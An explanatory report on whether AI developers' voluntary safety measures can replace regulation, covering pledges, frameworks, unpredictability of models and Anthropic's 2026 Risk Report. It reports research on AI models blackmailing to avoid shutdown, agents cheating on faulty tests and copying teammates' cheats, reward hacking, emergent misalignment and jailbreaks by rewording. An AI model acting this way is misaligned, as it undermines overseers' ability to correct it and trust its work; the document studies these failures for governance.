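# Can AI developers' voluntary risk assessments and prohibited-use policies replace regulation?

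## What are developers' voluntary safety measures, and what would it take for them to replace regulation?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) take steps to limit the harm their products could do, mostly without being legally required to. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, publish policies on how they will respond if they find any, and forbid certain uses in their terms of service. Governments differ over how much to rely on these voluntary measures. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, which came into force in 2024, while the United States federal government has relied mainly on the companies. After a White House meeting in September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the country would "stick to a self-regulatory framework" for the largest developers.

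### Models, developers, deployers and users

A general-purpose model is an AI model that a company trains on a large and varied body of data and that people can use for many tasks the company did not choose in advance. The same model may draft a letter, write software and answer a question about chemistry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, contrasts such models with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. The AI Act's legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is similar, and adds that other companies can build a general-purpose model into their products.

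The developer is the company that trains the model, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and the user is the person who types the request. If a hospital buys an assistant built on a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, the company that trained the model is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor using the assistant is the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is only a user, because the EU definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The distinction matters because the developer decides whether to release a model and with what safeguards, while deployers and users decide what to do with it.

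Most of the measures at issue come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

### The voluntary measures

A risk assessment is a developer's process for judging what harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are enough. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and released them anyway with additional safeguards. Developers commonly report such tests in a system card, a document they publish alongside the model.

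A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of these policies use "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can help novices make and use chemical or biological weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The level of dangerous ability that triggers the response is called a capability threshold. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Meta would release a model with suitable safeguards at the lowest of three levels, withhold it at the next, and stop development at the highest. Twelve companies published or updated a framework that year.

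A prohibited-use policy, also known as an acceptable use policy, is the list of forbidden uses in a developer's terms or licence. For example, a developer may forbid customers from using its model to write malicious software, and close the account of anyone who does. Closing accounts doesn't prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement.

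### Promises, contracts and laws

These measures differ greatly in who can drop them and who can enforce them, but people often obscure this by calling them all "rules" or "commitments".

| | Who writes it | Who can change or drop it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measure | The developer, alone or with others | The developer | Nobody outside the company, apart from general law on deception or negligence | A safety framework |
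| Contract term | Usually the developer; the customer accepts it | Usually the developer, for future use | The parties to the contract | A prohibited-use policy |
| Co-regulation | Industry writes or runs the rules | Industry, under a public authority's eye | The public authority, behind the industry body | Britain's code for broadcast advertising |
| Binding rule | A legislature or regulator | The legislature or regulator | A public authority or a court | The EU's AI Act |

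A developer adopts a prohibited-use policy voluntarily and can rewrite it, but a customer who accepts its terms owes the developer a legal duty to follow them. The policy does not normally require the developer to catch violators, and a third party harmed by a user normally cannot sue for breach of the policy.

Voluntary safety documents can also become partly subject to law. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, imposes transparency requirements on safety frameworks, which companies first wrote by choice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to co-regulation in this field. Signing it is voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen companies that had signed by December 2025, but its purpose is to help companies meet mandatory duties under the AI Act.

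General laws apply to AI even when they don't mention it. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 robocall law. Wildeford also notes that courts often consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a voluntary safety practice that enough developers adopt may become part of the standard by which courts judge the rest.

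### From the first White House pledges to the 2026 accord

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several published just in time for it. In August 2026 leading developers agreed with the Trump administration on a voluntary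 arrangement for government review of frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the arrangement, Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", on internal controls and outside auditing.

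The 2023 text set the pattern for much of what followed, and the Seoul signatories reaffirmed most of its contents. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight pledges. The companies would:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, to models' use of tools, and to whether a model could copy itself;
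- work towards sharing information on risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters, against theft;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are inappropriate;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
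- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges covered less than the list suggests. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the existing models that a new one had to exceed. Those pledges therefore excluded every model already on sale in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identifies a more serious gap. The companies promised to test their models, but the text has no rule on how the results should affect the decision to release a model or on when a company should make its weights public.

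### Useful, a step towards law, or a substitute for it

Defenders of voluntary measures may be making any of three claims, and they sometimes offer evidence for one as though it supported another.

The most modest claim about voluntary measures is that they are useful. A company that checks whether its model helps with bioweapons learns something it would not otherwise know, and can act on it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considers the September accord a positive step in many ways but holds that other questions of frontier governance remain open. Few dispute that the measures are useful, although Wildeford warns of "safety washing", in which a company makes a bold promise under public scrutiny and retreats once attention has moved on.

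A stronger claim is that voluntary measures are a step towards law. Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and those practices later became the basis of federal rules. On this view, a trial period shows legislators which requirements are workable before they write them into statute. The signatories' own documents support this reading. In 2023 the White House described the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The 2026 accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In 2023, Ee and O’Brien left open whether the pledges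 would help or block regulation. Since then, California and the EU have turned some of the practices into legal duties, but three years of pledges have not led to a US federal statute on frontier models, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

The claim that matters for policy is that voluntary measures can replace law. Few people say so outright, but a government acts on this claim when it accepts companies' pledges and opposes legislation, which is how Duball describes President Trump's position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Trump also defended self-regulation on the grounds that the models are so complex that outsiders can hardly get into them. Not all the signatories go as far as Trump. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark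 Zuckerberg of Meta each called the accord "a start", and OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in June.

This report assesses only whether voluntary measures can replace regulation. They could be useful, and even be the best available preparation for a law, without being able to replace one.

### What a substitute would have to do

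That work consists of six jobs. They are easiest to see in a familiar product, such as a new blood-thinning drug in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines.

1. *Fix an acceptable level of risk.* Every blood thinner causes some bleeding. The FDA decides whether the benefit justifies it, and the manufacturer's opinion does not settle the matter. AI developers set their own risk tolerance, the most harm they will accept. In the Seoul text they undertook to define thresholds with input from governments "as appropriate". Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

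2. *Cover every relevant developer.* Drug law binds a manufacturer that has never joined a trade association or signed a pledge. Voluntary measures reach those who volunteer. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and again at Seoul but are not among the six signatories of the 2026 accord, all of them American. Gaps of this kind also put pressure on the companies inside, because a careful developer may lose ground to one that spends less on safety.

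3. *Obtain truthful information.* The drug's maker has to hand over its trial results, including the bad ones, and commits an offence if it falsifies them. After the drug goes on sale it must report serious side effects. The Seoul signatories promised openness too, with an exception for sensitive commercial information where the harm of disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The text does not name anyone other than the company to make that judgement.

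4. *Have the information checked independently.* FDA reviewers analyse the trial data for themselves, and inspectors visit the factory. The equivalent for AI is an outside assessor, a person or body the developer does not employ, with enough access to find what the developer missed or left out.

5. *Stop or correct unsafe conduct.* The FDA can halt a trial, refuse approval or withdraw it later, whether or not the company agrees. At Seoul the developers committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. On paper that is a strong promise. The company that makes it also judges whether the condition has arisen, and loses the revenue if it decides that it has.

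6. *Impose penalties or provide a remedy.* A manufacturer that hides a danger faces fines and prosecution, and injured patients can often sue. The robocall case shows that general law does part of this job for AI already, at least when a person misuses a model in a way that was illegal anyway. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the 2026 accord.

Voluntary measures should be compared with a law that a legislature could realistically pass and an agency could realistically run. Regulation can do its jobs badly or with serious drawbacks. Wildeford cites American environmental reviews that take more than four or five years and hold up clean-energy projects. Voluntary measures therefore need not be flawless to replace regulation, but they must manage all six jobs, because each depends on the others. For example, a limit on risk means little if nobody outside the company can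 learn whether a model exceeds it, and an inspector who finds a danger but cannot stop the release can only advise the company.

The comparison with medicine fails in one respect, because a general-purpose model has no stated list of uses. A drug company seeks approval for a stated condition and dose, and a trial can test the drug for that use. Without such a list, it is hard for developers and regulators to know before release what they are approving.

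## Why can developers not fully predict what their models will do?

A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot calculate how it will behave from its design, as an engineer can calculate from a bridge's drawings what load it will carry. Without a list of uses, the company also cannot test everything people will ask of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from a new training run, or give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harm. Some properties of a new model are quite predictable, and it matters which ones, because a risk assessment is largely a forecast of how a model will behave once the public has it.

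### Learned behaviour and unreadable parameters

In conventional software, engineers write the rules. If a bank's program blocks transfers above £10,000, an auditor can find the line of code that sets the limit. A language model's behaviour is not written out in code this way. It depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which software adjusts during training without anyone deciding what each one does. The software feeds text into the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later training, the software adjusts the parameters further, using examples of good answers and rewards for results, such as code that works.

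The model therefore learns whatever improves its score, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting the next word overlaps only partly with giving accurate, helpful answers. Training with rewards can also produce this mismatch. If a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model can earn the reward with a correct program or with one that merely prints the answers the tests expect. Researchers call the second result reward hacking.

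The developer also cannot find such problems by reading the parameters. Anthropic's research page on the subject, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, says of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A model spreads each piece of information across many parameters, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain models' inner workings, has produced partial methods that rest on large simplifying assumptions.

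Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems of direct practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand the models' mechanisms fully and now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Both teams still do interpretability research. Anthropic's researchers use their methods to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, which is easier than listing in advance everything a model might do.

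As an easier alternative, developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Lindsey expects this reasoning to become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

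### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss, its average error at predicting text, very well because it falls smoothly as they add computing power, data and parameters. Companies use these regular curves, called scaling laws, to plan expensive training runs from cheap ones. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement in it does not show whether the model can write a working exploit, which is what someone worried about cyberattacks wants to know.

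In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. The same year, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes. On tasks that test such an ability, small models do no better than chance, but scores climb steeply past a certain model size. Wei and colleagues listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences.

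Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, the jumps look sudden because marking schemes give no credit for a nearly correct answer, and the suddenness disappears when researchers use a smoother measure. For example, suppose a problem has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* solves the whole problem with probability *p*¹⁰.

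| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on each step (left column) rises steadily, but the score on whole problems (right column) barely rises until accuracy on each step passes 70%, and then it climbs sharply. A team that tested only whole problems, on a hundred questions, would probably record a zero for the first two models and then see the ability appear suddenly in a later one.

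This explanation makes emergence much less mysterious, but it offers limited reassurance about safety. For many dangers, all-or-nothing scoring is the relevant measure, since an exploit with nine correct steps out of ten usually doesn't work. A developer can predict a jump in that score only by first finding a smoother measure of the right task.

Later research suggests that smooth measures help predict performance on some tasks, but that irregular trends remain common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) followed a simple trend as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend at all. Small changes in set-up also mattered. One commonsense quiz gave a clean trend in one research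 group's experiments and an up-and-down curve in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used a fairly demanding standard, counting a curve as predictable only if it was close to a straight line after a simple transformation. They also say that better techniques may overcome the difficulty.

One such technique appeared in November 2026. The usual method fails on hard tasks because the small, cheap models all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by giving the models help, for example by including part of a worked solution in the question. With enough help even small models score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases. Leaving aside limits at the top and bottom of the curve, the team modelled accuracy as

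accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃),

where *C* is the scale of the model (the logarithm of its training computation or its number of parameters), *H* is the amount of help, the β terms are constants estimated from the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Because *C* and *H* enter the same sum, extra help has the same effect as extra scale. The researchers can therefore estimate the curve from small models with help and then set *H* to zero to predict a large model without it.

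The method cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 on school mathematics problems, competition mathematics and a set of expert exam questions. In one family of models, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted to within 3 points the score of a model trained with a thousand times more computation than any they had used for the forecast. They hope that safety teams will use such laws to anticipate dangerous capabilities. The forecast needs a benchmark for the ability, and for the simpler forms of help it also needs worked solutions. A developer could therefore apply it to a danger on its list, though this would be awkward for biological weapons, but not to an ability that nobody had thought to test.

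### Training that changes behaviour elsewhere

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning meant to change one behaviour sometimes changes others as well.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known case, a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on programming examples where the assistant supplied code with security holes. The models wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the change, and the apparent purpose of supplying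 it seems to matter. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have missed the problem.

A change that looks harmless can have dangerous effects. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic, as a company might naturally want for a consumer product. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. The models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

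Safety training has the opposite problem, since the developer wants the effect to spread and it may not. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried various ways of training such behaviour out of the company's Claude models, using Claude Sonnet 4 for most comparisons.

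The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant's responses to the same kind of scenario also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. This data matched the improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of transcripts resembling the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit.

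Training on the near-copies also lowered the score on the test they resembled without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who relied on them would have seen a better test result from a model that was hardly safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two commercial models that Anthropic trained on such data, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues found several of their results surprising and cannot fully explain some of them, which they warn limits their ability to predict how the techniques will behave in new settings.

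OpenAI had a less encouraging result with a related method. In March 2026, its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described three versions of a small reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, one on as many about AIs that behave badly, and one on neither. All three then received the same training in reasoning. On questions close to the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad behavior scored similarly on all but two tests, and on one of those two the version trained on bad behavior did better. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly. The researchers had no good explanation for the cases where bad examples helped. OpenAI used a single set of documents and left out the usual safety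 training, so its result does not contradict Anthropic's, but it does mean that one company's success is weak evidence about what a somewhat different training method will do.

The most hopeful evidence comes from failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is part of making a commercial model. In December 2026, Lindsey still gave the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason for Anthropic's interpretability research.

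### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning after release

Even a developer that understood its model perfectly at release would have a limited view of what customers will run a year later. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of improvement comes from techniques applied after initial training. One technique is to let the model use more computing power on each question to work through intermediate steps before answering. This lets it solve harder problems without any change to its parameters. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of *training* computation may therefore miss some of the gain, so legislators face the same difficulty as developers.

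Tools give a model other kinds of abilities. A model that only produces text can explain how to book a flight, but with a web browser and a payment card it can book one. Customers also write their own instructions, connect the model to their email and databases, and fine-tune it on their own records. If a developer offers 20 optional tools, customers can choose among more than a million combinations, and the developer will have tested very few. Customers can do all this with an open-weight model without the developer knowing.

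Work on hints shows that a model's score can depend heavily on what accompanies a question. Without help, models in the family that van Adrichem and colleagues studied scored at about the level of noise on school mathematics until they reached 10²² operations of training computation. When the prompt included a worked solution with half the words hidden, models with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. That is a lot of help, and most users couldn't provide it. But some users, including malicious ones, have expertise of their own, and a test without hints would have put the smaller models' ability at zero. How much effort testers should put into elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, is a problem for every risk assessment.

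Safety training can also fail to carry over to new settings. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted through tools. The fix was also hard to foresee. When they added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, the model's behaviour on the blackmail tests and similar ones improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Researchers have also bypassed safety training with small changes in wording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, and by translating requests into a language that was rare in the training data.

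### Agents that copy one another

Companies now run teams of agents, which are models that plan and act through tools with little human direction. Agents in a team read and build on each other's work, but most safety research has tested models one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, running on six commercial models, to investigate what those tests miss.

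Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of the tests, so every correct program would fail that test. Each agent was told not to bypass the tests or tailor its code to them, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

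Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same model in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of their members' submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. Few developers would think to test whether such an ordinary sentence affects safety.

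Once a cheat appeared in the record, it spread.

| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains a teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| New problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as an earlier accepted cheat | 70% | 32% when the earlier record was empty |
| New problem for a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% when the earlier record was empty |
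| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour has cheated | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |
| An honest agent posts a warning, but the record labels the cheat accepted | 82% | 20% when the cheat has no label |

Catching cheats only partly stopped later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the cheats in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

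Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. The label may work as permission, as its large effect suggests. The code may also supply a method that the agents would not otherwise have found, as the results on rejected cheats suggest.

When the models could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more. This does not mean that one company has solved the problem, because Hu and colleagues, whose work Vaid discusses, found in a different set-up that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

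The percentages need to be read with caution because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one model for 14 of the 17, and gave the agents only programming problems with a faulty test, which real teams meet less often. Cheating also did not always spread. On a second problem in the networks of 256, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Even so, the difference between 7% and 94% shows that a developer who tested this model alone would have measured its behaviour correctly and still have had little idea what it would do in a team.

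### Failures too rare for a test to find

Suppose none of these complications arose, and a developer could test a model under exactly the conditions of use. Scale alone would still cause trouble. Say the developer runs 10,000 independent tests for some dangerous behaviour and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

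(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/10,000.

At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer cannot tell from the tests. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure. The difference matters far more when a failure means usable instructions for a nerve agent than when it means a rude answer.

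The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and are a random sample of real use, but usually neither is true. Ten thousand prompts generated from a hundred templates provide much less information than ten thousand independent ones. Real users make requests that the testers did not imagine, their habits change over time, and malicious users reword a request until it works. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

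Running more of the same tests does not help when the tests differ from real use. Suppose one request in a thousand is in a language that the tests leave out, and the model's safeguards fail on a tenth of those requests. At 100 million requests a day, the safeguards would fail 10,000 times a day, and the developer could run a billion tests in other languages without finding any of these failures.

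Researchers have made progress on the problem of scale. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so if it refuses a dangerous question 999 times in 1,000, it will normally pass a test that asks the question once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that a question will produce a harmful answer, which it calls the elicitation probability. This is 0.1% for the question above and might be one in a billion for another. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities.

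They first estimate the elicitation probability *p* for each question in a modest test set. They then convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), because statistical theory suggests that the highest scores in a large sample should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Finally, they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of questions they expect after release.

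To check the forecasts, the team generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a test set of 1,000 or fewer questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures developers. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test that finds no problems gives no estimate at all.

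Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and later questions come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt. Their forecasts therefore account for the number of uses but not for differences between tests and real use. Their experiments extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many queries, while they note that models in public use answer billions of queries a day.

### What developers can and cannot forecast

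Measures of AI capability that combine many benchmarks, such as the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, have risen fairly regularly. Bengio and colleagues consider current trends consistent with continued improvement up to 2030, but find it plausible that progress will slow down, keep its pace or speed up dramatically. A combined index is also a poor measure of particular dangers, because the same rise could come mainly from better mathematics or mainly from better hacking.

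Developers can predict the loss of a larger model of the same design and, if recent trends hold, roughly how fast overall capability will grow. With the newest methods, they can often predict a model's score on a benchmark they have already chosen, and how often a behaviour they have already defined will occur in use that resembles their tests. They cannot reliably predict which untested abilities a new model will have, or how a change in training will affect unrelated behaviour. They also cannot predict with much confidence how the model will act with tools, instructions and other agents that were not in the tests.

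The successful forecasts all depended on someone specifying the behaviour and the conditions beforehand. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model, with certain tools, gave no useful help on 500 questions about pathogens. To conclude that the model is safe to release, the company must also argue that those were the right questions, that its testers drew out the most capable answers the model could give, and that customers will use the model in much the same way as the testers did.

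## What does a developer's own risk assessment show?

In a risk assessment, a developer describes how a model could cause serious harm, sets a capability threshold, tests what the model can do when pushed, and tests the safeguards. It then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, decides what to do with the model, and publishes an account of the assessment.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models that the company had on July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model, known only as Model 2, that the company used internally. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models or automated research was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed both parts of the report and agreed, but had serious doubts about the evidence.

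### Routes to harm

An assessment begins with threat models, which describe how a model could cause harm. Anthropic used three. In the first, a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and does great damage in a high-stakes setting. In the second, models automate research and development, including AI research, and dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them. In the third, people use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

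Testers need to specify how a model could lead to harm so that they know what to measure. If the worry is that a novice could make a weapon, they need to find out whether the model helps with the steps at which novices usually fail. They would learn much less about this from the model's high score on a biology exam.

In its analysis of misalignment, Anthropic judged that customers' use of its models was less likely to lead to a catastrophe than its own use of them. A developer's internal agents may work on its code and run close to its most sensitive systems. If Anthropic is right, regulators who check a model at its public release will do so after the more dangerous period has begun.

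One of the eight claims in Anthropic's case on misalignment is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic had to include it because a danger missing from the list of threats is not tested. The three threat models leave out criminals who use a model to hack, although Anthropic ships safeguards against hacking with its general-release models. They also leave out lesser harms, such as false medical advice, so a "low" rating does not cover everything a model might do.

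### Thresholds with and without numbers

Developers often define a capability threshold in words, such as "meaningful help" to a novice. Suppose 25 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and another 25 with only a search engine. Five people in the first group succeed, and three in the second. One analyst could say that the model raised the success rate by two-thirds, and another that a difference of two people is probably luck. Unless the developer set a numerical threshold beforehand, it decides what counts as meaningful after seeing the result.

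Anthropic does have a number for one of its thresholds, but people still disagreed about whether its models had reached it. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
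- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said its models did not meet the threshold for extra safeguards. According to a report carried by Webull, the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement.

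METR then spent 11 weeks on the question. It examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The estimate varies a good deal with the method, based on figures from Lorica and from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

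| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Figure in an earlier Anthropic system card | about 1.7 times |
| The same estimate with newer internal models added | about 1.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

When the threshold is exactly two, the result can depend on the method chosen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it.

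In a securities filing that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had done so. The company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The change does not prove the August judgement was wrong, because the models improved in between and the threshold covers expectations as well as observations. But an early warning is meant to trigger safeguards in time. If progress is now twice as fast, a judgement that comes three months late allows as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

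### Drawing out the model's ability

Whether a model appears to have reached a threshold depends on elicitation, which can include writing better prompts, supplying tools, fine-tuning the model, switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and trying more than once. If a model completes a task on 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually record a failure, but a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

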